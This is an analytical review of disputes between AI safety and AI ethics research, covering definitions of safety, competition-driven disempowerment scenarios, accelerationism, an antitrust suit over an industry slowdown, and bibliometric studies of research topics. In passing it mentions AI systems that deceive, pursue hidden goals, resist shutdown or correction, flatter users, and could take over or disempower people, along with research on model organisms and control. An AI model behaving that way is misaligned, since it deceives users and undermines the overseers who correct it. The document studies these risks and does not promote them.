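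The argument that safety research took money from work on present harms assumes that safety grants would otherwise have gone to that work. Some might have, but effective altruists ranked causes by expected benefit and would probably have spent much of the money on malaria nets or pandemic research instead. The contrast between DAIR's $3.7 million and Open Philanthropy's $81.7 million in the same year is clearer evidence of unequal resources than of one side taking money from the other.

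The claim about companies is harder to judge. Transformer accuses their leaders of "safety-washing", or warning of catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the people to trust to prevent it. But the same article quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said that papers about AI's downsides faced a much higher bar than papers about its benefits. A company may like general warnings from its chief executive but dislike specific findings from its staff. If so, safety and ethics researchers have a similar complaint.

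Safety researchers also argue that extinction would be worse than any harm from AI so far. That is a reason to spend something on preventing it, even if the chance is small, but it does not justify ignoring discrimination. Adam Gleave, one of McLean's interviewees, thought the two sides often wanted the same things. He said that both want independent audits and tests before release, and that keeping a language model from producing abuse is good practice for controlling a stronger one.

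Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think such shared problems offer the best way forward. They warn that open hostility drives away newcomers, and that polite coexistence, such as holding separate panels on fairness and alignment, leaves each side to rediscover what the other already knows.

### What should "AI safety" cover?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition that would remove the boundary between fairness research and technical safety research. A project would count as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This would include *Gender Shades*, as well as work on privacy, misinformation and machines that resist shutdown.

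Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that most safety researchers would accept the definition if shown it, but that many do not follow it in their work. The two philosophers distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides what they do. Researchers who define safety as preventing harm often treat it in practice as the study of catastrophes from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering, the tradition from which Kroll and colleagues criticize the field. Bias and privacy are marginal concerns under both approaches.

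The label influences what students read, who reviews a paper, which projects a funder considers and whom a government invites to advise it on AI safety. A minister who hears only from people who study loss of control may conclude that a discriminatory hospital program is another department's responsibility. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both groups included in these discussions, and want funders to judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent.

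Their definition has drawbacks. Preventing deception by a highly capable machine and auditing a court's risk scores require different skills, and specialists need some way to find each other. The definition also depends on a project's aims, so a company could call almost any product improvement safety research by naming a harm it might reduce. And agreeing on the name doesn't settle how to weigh a well-documented harm to thousands of patients against an uncertain danger to everyone. A funder who adopts the definition still has to choose between them, but can no longer reject either for belonging to the wrong field.

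## 2017 to 2026: market competition as the danger or as the protection

People who agree on which harms matter may still disagree about what causes them. Some researchers think competition will push companies to hand decisions to machines faster than anyone can check them. Some investors think competition keeps companies useful and honest, so they worry most about anything that slows it down. As a result, the researchers' list of failures includes races, job losses and dependence, while the investors' list includes late cures and lost growth.

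### Chiang's strawberry fields and Alexander's reply

In 2017 Elon Musk described an imaginary AI whose job was to pick strawberries. To pick as many as possible, it destroyed civilization and covered the Earth in strawberry fields. Later that year the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, used the example to argue that such fears come from Silicon Valley's own way of doing business. His argument has four steps:

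1. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like. It might be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that only proves theorems.
2. Technologists nevertheless imagine one that grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and ignores the consequences.
3. Technology companies already try to do this, and the market doesn't reward their managers for stopping to ask whether they should.
4. So the technologists are describing unchecked capitalism, and their fear is no evidence of a real threat.

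Chiang did not accuse the people warning about AI of lying. He reasoned that if the warnings were a trick to distract people from the sale of their data, Mark Zuckerberg would be giving the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Chiang worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He also mentioned Uber, which persuaded drivers with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He suspected that people preferred designing a friendly AI to regulating an industry because designing one was more fun.

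The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted that the imagined superintelligence resembles a corporation but explained the resemblance differently. Evolution favours reproduction, markets favour profit, and elections favour whatever wins votes, all without regard to the rest of what people value. A superintelligence with a narrow goal would be another process of this kind, so it would look like a corporation. Alexander argued that this likeness doesn't show the machine is impossible, just as a fusion power plant's likeness to a star doesn't show that nobody will build the plant. He also joked that famous physicists had thought of black holes because they themselves sucked up all their universities' money. He distrusted amateur diagnoses of projection because anyone can invent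 one like this.

Alexander's reply refutes Chiang's last step, because a fear can be justified whatever its origin. Chiang's first step is also weak, because Omohundro had given a reason to expect machines with different goals to behave alike: even the mathematician could prove more theorems with more computers. Alexander hardly used that argument, and some of his readers complained that he had attacked Chiang's reasoning without arguing that the danger was real. Others said he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism.

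Chiang's essay gives a plausible reason why people who ran fast-growing companies found the strawberry machine easy to believe in and looked for the remedy in software, but it doesn't explain where the idea came from. Alexander pointed out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. That history is a little too simple, since Yudkowsky's first audience, the Extropians, already admired free markets. Still, Norbert Wiener, who was not a Silicon Valley capitalist, imagined the bottle factory in 1960.

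*Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) quotes Chiang's later remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism", and tries to separate failures of the technology from those caused by capitalism. A model that answers confidently without evidence has a technological problem, while who pays for the electricity and whether publishers lose their income are questions about incentives. The two are hard to separate, however, since a company may train its model to sound confident because customers like it.

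### How obedient machines can add up to a disaster

Other researchers connected AI risk with capitalism differently, arguing that competition itself could produce a catastrophe even if every machine did what its owner wanted.

Suppose two banks use AI to approve loans, and each employs people to check the decisions. A bank that dismisses its checkers works faster and takes customers from its rival, but if both do so, mistakes pile up and neither has an advantage. One bank's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, might be:

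| | Rival keeps its checkers | Rival dismisses its checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps its checkers | 10 | 4 |
| Bank dismisses its checkers | 14 | 7 |

Each bank earns more by dismissing its checkers, whatever its rival does, so both dismiss them and each makes $7 million instead of $10 million. A fine of more than $4 million for dismissing checkers would change the result, but neither bank can solve the problem alone. The mailing lists' rational-agent model leaves out this failure because it includes only a single machine and its off switch.

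In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) urged technical researchers to take such cases seriously. They classified problems by how many people hand over tasks and how many AI systems receive them. The main question with one person and one system is whether the machine does what its user wants, but when there are many of each, every user may be satisfied while the group as a whole does something nobody chose. They listed unsafe development races and economic displacement of people among the social conditions that could lead to human extinction. They also argued that AI could cause extinction without becoming as intelligent as a person.

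They thought their field's habits partly explained why there was so little technical work on extinction. Computer scientists had no culture of publishing about the harm a new technology might do, and some academics avoided the subject because of its association with science fiction. Of the 29 research directions they described, 12 concern one person and one system, and only four concern several people and several systems. They wanted directions with existing work to build on, so the imbalance probably reflects which problems computer scientists had already made tractable.

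Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later described a "production web", in which companies automate their management to act faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually these companies supply one another with everything they need and no longer depend on human workers or customers, so they lose nothing by harming people.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, widened the list of causes. She contrasted the usual *decisive* catastrophe, a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Forged videos and personalized propaganda have made public argument almost impossible, and criminals use networks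 of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For example, people who cannot agree on what is true will struggle to agree on how to help the unemployed.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis gives the two research communities a reason to work together, because the harms that AI ethics researchers study become possible causes of the catastrophe that safety researchers fear. But she does not say how much damage a society can absorb before it reaches the critical point, so nobody could use her account to tell whether a society was close. And some ethics researchers, who think discrimination is serious enough in itself, may not welcome an argument that it matters more because it might contribute to extinction.

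### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the most developed version of the argument from competition. Krueger was one of the six researchers, which links it directly to his earlier work with Critch. They reason as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
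2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because companies, armies and governments need people to do the work.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will be better at earning the reward.
5. Losses in one system spread to others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profit on lobbying and advertising.
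6. If people lose influence everywhere, they may become permanently unable to command resources or change their situation, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The second step is the most original. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because other people pay for the buyer's own work. None of them has to care about the buyer. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If machines earned most of that income for their owners, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people need. The machines' operators might also outbid ordinary people for land and energy.

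Governments also depend on people, as taxpayers and as soldiers who might refuse an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies with *rentier states*, which get much of their money from oil and can more easily ignore their citizens. Paying everyone an income from the AI companies' profits would keep people fed, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

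This could happen without any machine disobeying, and at first it might look like prosperity. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while automation is partial and collapse before it is complete. Good wages early on would therefore be weak evidence against the argument.

One objection to the third step is that Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. So people who already have rights may be able to keep them after their labour stops mattering. Retired people also keep their votes and pensions without working. But they live in countries where most other adults still work, and no country has yet tried to manage without human labour.

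People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues counter that the English landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owners can lose political power when the economy changes, but it is much weaker evidence for extinction, since the aristocrats did not starve.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues allow enough for resistance. In both accounts, feedback only makes things worse, and society moves towards disaster with little opposition. Borrowing an image from a historian of warfare, Jedlička argues that a technology may open a door, but people decide whether to go through it. He expects people to organize, argue and fight over AI, possibly long before it has the powers these writers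 fear.

His criticism of the scenarios is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues did ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answered that companies would spend their profits from automation on swaying the governments and public opinion that might restrain them, and that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their place to those who don't. The second argument describes the same problem the banks had, and governments have sometimes solved it. Laws against child labour bind every employer in a country, so no factory loses business to a local rival by obeying. The argument is therefore strongest for competition between countries, where nobody can easily impose the fine.

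People for whom institutions have never worked well may also doubt the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Kulveit and colleagues concede that present institutions are imperfect, but they assume that these work fairly well and that AI might make them worse. DAIR's researchers start from communities that already have little influence over companies or governments. For those communities, AI would more likely continue an existing institutional failure than cause a new one.

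### Delay as the main failure

In October 2023 the technology investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that markets discipline sellers, because a company that disappoints its customers must improve or go out of business. He wrote that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, and that technology can solve any material problem. These beliefs imply that delay is the failure to fear. He called deaths a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was held back. He also listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a campaign against technology.

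Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, goes further. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its supporters see technology and capital as a single process that resembles evolution and drives life to spread and use more energy. They think people should speed this process up. They fear over-regulation, stagnation, and a few companies and governments controlling all the powerful AI.

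Delay can kill people, and many lists of AI risks leave it out. Suppose an AI system would save a million lives a year, and waiting a year would make it safer. With about eight billion people alive, the wait would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of everyone's death by more than 0.0125 percentage points. That calculation ignores future generations, so it does not depend on longtermism. But if waiting would not make the system safer, a million people would die for no benefit. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers and governments would use the time well.

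Market discipline also works only if customers notice defects. The Black patients whose needs the hospital program underestimated had not bought it and could not switch to another, so competition between software companies gave them little protection.

Some optimists expect competition between machines, as well as between sellers, to protect people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. One guest, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, expected people to have AI assistants that would block manipulation by other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argued, much as Hanson had to Yudkowsky in 2008, that discoveries spread through the industry too fast for anybody to keep a decisive lead. This argument is a good answer to the fear that one machine will dominate, but it barely addresses the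 fear that many competing machines will make people unnecessary.

Koçak and colleagues found that guests who disagreed about extinction or jobs differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether a few people would get most of the gains and whether the labour market would recover without government help. They also differed over values, such as how much disruption a better future would justify. The guests all came from one podcast, and the language models had to supply unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions. Even so, the finding suggests that evidence about markets could change which dangers some people expect.

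### AI as a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so and stayed under human control. They rejected both the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI takeover. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected organizations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, even if the models improve quickly.

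They thought the effect of competition depended on the industry. Uber and Cruise gave up their self-driving car programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. A crash is public and people know whose car it was, so carelessness costs the company money. Regulators have more to do in industries where harm is harder to trace to a company.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave priority to harms that AI could worsen through ordinary business and politics, including discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, poorer working conditions, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They ranked a paperclip-style takeover much lower, because an owner would test a machine on small jobs before trusting it with large ones, and a machine that took instructions so literally would fail. They also opposed restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, since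 that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' defences.

Safety researchers reply that a machine could pass every small test and misbehave only once it had power. Kulveit and colleagues would add that competition might make owners skip the tests. The second reply is easier to check, because Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's view gains support if companies keep people in charge of those decisions as the models improve, and loses support if companies quickly remove them, even if nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

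### What three manifestos have in common

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three of these communities by reading one text from each. They used *The Problem* (2025) by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, for people worried about extinction; Andreessen's manifesto for the accelerationists; and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) for critics of present-day AI. They asked what future each text describes, how it treats the social order, what role it gives to science and technology, and how much people can still change.

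| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, unless governments stop superintelligence | Unlimited growth and abundance | Technology that serves marginalized communities |
| Social order | Whoever owns superintelligence gains briefly, then everyone loses | Builders create wealth that reaches everybody | Elites benefit unless communities gain power |
| Science and technology | A force that may escape human direction | The source of material and moral progress | A political activity, which people may refuse |
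| Who can change the outcome | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities acting together |

Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents one future as inevitable unless people adopt its preferred remedy. They argued that such stories narrow the choices governments consider, and recommended trying policies on a small scale and correcting them as evidence arrives. But a warning that something will happen unless people act assumes that they can prevent it. The term "deterministic" fits Andreessen better, since he treats progress through free markets as the only route to prosperity.

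A manifesto is also a poor sample of a community. Its writers want to persuade, so they leave out doubts and disagreements. Readers of MIRI's text could not have learned from it that some of the safety researchers McLean interviewed thought a machine takeover unlikely. Andreessen speaks for himself. DAIR's document is mainly about how to treat research participants, so it would be unfair to infer much from the absence of extinction in it. Oldenburg and Papyshev sorted the groups by their views of risk before comparing them, which guaranteed some of the differences. They acknowledge that they offer only a snapshot and cannot say how these ideas reach governments.

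### When a shared slowdown looks like a cartel

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers claim that this amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the United States.

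The complaint also cites a statement that senior employees of several AI companies had signed in July. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a worldwide effort. Someone who thinks like Critch and Krueger would say the employees were describing the banks' problem and asking for the rule that would solve it, but the subscribers' lawyers saw the statement as an early sign of coordination.

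The same table can show competition as the danger or as the protection. If "keeps its checkers" becomes "keeps its prices high", the two banks are a price-fixing cartel, and competition law exists to make such agreements fail. The law rests on the assumption that customers gain when competitors cannot restrain one another. American courts have been reluctant to make an exception for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful.

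The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. He shares the researchers' fear but trusts competition and public law to deal with it. The suit has weaknesses, since executives can praise the same essay in public without agreeing to do anything. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman said companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude.

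Hawley's suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that protected the public could also protect the leading companies from new rivals. But in their case, the subscribers measure the damage by what customers get for their money. In 2017 Chiang complained that judging harm this way had let Google, Facebook and Amazon escape antitrust scrutiny, because they became dominant without raising prices for consumers.

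## 2020 to 2025: what counts of published papers show

Several groups have counted research papers to find out which AI failures researchers study and which they don't. Papers show what people spent months working on, whereas manifestos and lawsuits record what they say about the dangers of AI. The groups made different choices about where to look, what to call "safety" and how to sort thousands of abstracts.

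### Three subfields and 28 papers

In *Whose Safety?*, one of the largest counts, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether the growth of AI safety research had brought more attention to the harm AI does to Black people. They started from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he were humanity in general. They predicted that safety research would leave out racial harm and said in advance which results would prove them wrong.

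One count of published papers began with 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and labelled the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model from the same family reread the 8,374 safety and ethics candidates and removed those that treated the subject as a side issue, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded each remaining paper's topic and methods.

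The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Their share rose fastest after 2023. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

Three subfields made up 72% of the safety papers. There were 761 papers on interpretability, 422 on *red-teaming* (attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave), and 398 on training models to behave as their developers intend. Only 28 papers were mainly about the subjects that feature most in public warnings of catastrophe: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on keeping a possibly misaligned model under control, and one on biological risks.

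The count of 28 overstates the neglect because each paper was assigned only one main topic. A paper on tricking a model into explaining how to make a bioweapon, for example, would probably count as red-teaming. The interpretability total is on the high side because Silva and Oduro counted any general insight into how models represent information or reason as safety research, even if it came from a toy model.

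They also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used:

| Share of papers using | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named a Black community. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. Some of these papers described safety methods that had gone wrong. For example, researchers found that filters for toxic language harmed speakers of African American English, but presented this as a problem of bias.

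Part of this result follows from how the papers were labeled. The model was instructed to label papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated the bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro admit this, so they also examined each paper's vocabulary separately from its label. Only three of the 254 papers on race described the harm in safety terms. That is good evidence that the two communities use different words for harm, but it does not support the paper's larger claim that researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depending on who is harmed. Someone who studies how software handles a dialect may choose an ethics conference because the reviewers there know the subject.

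The labels are fairly reliable. A model from another company agreed with the first model on whether to keep or drop a paper in 98% of cases. The two agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper, with a kappa of 0.46. One of the researchers settled the disagreements that mattered to the findings, and chose the original label 73% of the time.

A more important limitation is that Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the separate conference tracks for data sets and benchmarks. People who test for dangerous capabilities often produce a benchmark. Companies put many of their own test results in documents that accompany a new model, and safety researchers often post their work online without waiting for a conference. The count of 28 is therefore a poor estimate of how much work people had done on these dangers, though it does show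 how little had reached the field's most prestigious conference programmes.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked whether safety and ethics researchers, who had formed separate communities in the 2010s, work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers. They classified papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They then labeled each author based on that author's papers.

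The main measure is *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to associate. Here it means the share of co-author pairs in which both people have the same label. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1%. Pairing people at random from two groups of about this size would give roughly 50%.

That figure probably exaggerates the separation. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 were mixed, or 51%. Roytburg and Miller also report that safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own group, and ethics researchers 68.2%. These numbers fit together if there are only two groups:

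- For every 100 links between safety researchers, 73.5% implies about 36 links from safety to ethics.
- If those 36 links are the other 31.8% of ethics researchers' collaborations, there are about 77 links between ethics researchers.
- Then 177 of the 213 links are within a group, which is 83.1%.

So the calculation apparently either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. Either choice hides many of the people who work on both subjects.

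The labeling method also creates some similarity between co-authors. If two people write a paper about attacks on chatbots, both are assigned its safety keywords, so they will tend to have the same label even if neither has avoided working with ethics researchers.

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against two *null models*, which are randomized networks that show how much homophily chance alone would produce. In one, they kept every link and assigned the labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but randomly changed who had worked with whom. Homophily was much higher in the real network than in either model. But both methods break the connection between a paper and its authors' labels, so neither corrects for the similarity that comes from sharing a paper.

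The null models are more damaging to another of the paper's claims. According to the abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, but the detailed results are about authors. The paper traces the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of those chains. With the labels shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network however it is divided, so the result is little evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

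The share of researchers who are connected to each other is better evidence of a gap. A chain of five or fewer links connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. The two communities are farther apart than chance would predict, but by much less than one might conclude from the 83.1% of pairs without such a chain.

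People can also learn from each other without writing together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this in 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, including preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and it rated 95.4% as "disengaged". A paper could receive this lowest score just for never mentioning the other field, although they describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal. Someone proving a theorem about fair lending, for example, has little reason to discuss machines that resist shutdown. Of the few papers that engaged, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems and 32 were openly hostile. Hostility was more common in ethics papers, and attempts at connection were more common in safety papers.

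### What companies study, and when

Conference counts combine papers from companies and universities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, separated them to see whether companies study what happens after people start using their products. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. A language model identified 1,178 as research on safety or reliability and sorted them into eight categories. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

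Safety accounted for a larger share of companies' papers (16%) than of universities' (12%). Companies' work was also cited more, with 119,845 citations to 1,527 papers, compared with 78,858 citations to the universities' 3,578. But the companies concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing them, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-stakes subjects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. About 67 company papers matched, or 4% of everything the companies published on generative AI, not just their safety research. Only about six company papers matched words such as "sycophancy", "persuasion" or "addictive". The sample ended a month before OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

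The keyword search for medical papers looked for terms related to hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it could have missed a paper on whether a chatbot gives patients good advice. The researchers also left out the reports that companies publish with their models, which include some of this testing. The citation count missed about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would have made the companies' influence look even greater.

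Strauss and colleagues blame both money and ideology. A company has little reason to publish proof that its product gives dangerous medical advice, because a patient's lawyer could use it in court. People who expect the worst harm to come from the model itself will study the model and pay less attention to the business that sells it. Both are plausible, but they are less convincing as a full account because only 6% of papers by academics matched the same keywords, even though academics do not sell chatbots and many do not worry about extinction.

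Access to data may explain more of the gap. Companies hold records of what users ask and how models answer, while outsiders have to rely on incident reports, a few released collections of conversations, and their own tests of public models. If so, the companies know most about harm in everyday use but have reasons not to publish it, and the academics who would publish it don't have the data.

### A forecast that left out what researchers believe

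In 2024, a group of researchers tried to predict which subjects companies would go on neglecting. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They found 80 relevant papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into eleven categories:

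| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misalignment | 1 |
| Safety when many AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

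For each category, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback serves these aims well because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult people.

Few of the papers counted cover deliberately built examples of misalignment. Researchers call these examples *model organisms*, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. A team might train a small model to deceive, then check whether a safety method removes the deception. But news that a company had built a deceptive model could alarm the public, and the results might lead to new regulation or help show in court that the company knew about a danger. A company also learns little about improving its products from a simple model built to misbehave.

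Delaney and colleagues therefore expected three subjects to remain neglected: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and forgetting. They thought Anthropic might be an exception and continue working on model organisms even against its apparent interests, because its researchers had pioneered them.

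Silva and Oduro found only three conference papers on model organisms in six years, from any institution, which seems to confirm the forecast. But the companies' own publications include such work. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described a model they had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal, so that other teams could practise finding it. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that training a model to give wrong answers in one narrow area could make it misbehave in others, and they studied how to detect and reverse the change. Anthropic's work is the exception that Delaney and colleagues allowed for, but OpenAI's is harder to reconcile with their forecast. These two examples show that reputational risk has not stopped companies from studying model organisms, though they do not show how much of the companies' research now goes into this work.

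The prediction was probably wrong because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of the companies' leaders and employees. They knew that concern about large-scale risks had helped to inspire all three companies, but they could not tell how it would affect the choice of topics, and they thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew. When a company does research that its incentives seem to discourage, its researchers' beliefs become a more likely explanation. But the incentives may also have changed. Once companies sell models that carry out long tasks alone, studying deception becomes commercially useful, because a model that deceives its user is a defective product.

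The counts are also small enough for minor decisions to matter. Each paper is more than 1% of the total, and a programming error excluded some papers from the first version of the study. The zero for interacting AI systems is misleading. DeepMind had published relevant work, including a set of tests for cooperation called Melting Pot, but the search missed it for reasons such as a title without the right keywords. The study covered only large-scale accidents and misuse, so it cannot show whether companies neglected research on discrimination.

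### Why one review found a broad field

An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), seems to contradict the others. It disputes the common belief that AI safety is mainly about extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened more than 2,700 results and kept 383 papers whose authors gave safety as a reason for the work.

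The review sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program that learns badly because people have mislabelled some of its training pictures. Others covered attacks on models, poor monitoring and robots that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, covered machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. The review concluded that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering tradition that made aircraft and power stations safer.

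The search terms helped to produce that conclusion. Statisticians worried about outliers long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and a search for "robust" will find their successors. The five main counts used very different ideas of what to include:

| Study | Papers | Where they came from | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 383 | Mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 | Work motivated by safe AI, including robustness to noise |
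| Delaney and colleagues | 80 | Three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 | Five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability of generative AI, including bias |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | Twelve conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Safety and ethics, including robustness and explainability |
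| Silva and Oduro | 6,408 | Main tracks of ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Ethics, and safety in the sense of misalignment, misuse and catastrophe |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could count a paper on recognizing road signs in fog as safety research. Silva and Oduro would put it under reliability, and Strauss and colleagues would leave it out because the program does not generate content.

Silva and Oduro tested how much labeling choices matter by comparing their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the same papers. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics, Silva and Oduro gave 81% the same label. Of the 1,882 papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Researchers broadly agree on what counts as AI ethics, but the field of AI safety can be several times larger or smaller depending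 on how they define it.

Breadth also has a different meaning in each review, so research can be broad in one sense and narrow in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found many kinds of technical failure, but none of their eight categories is specifically about discrimination, unemployment or the concentration of power. Silva and Oduro looked at whom the research was about and found that most safety papers never mention anyone who might be harmed.

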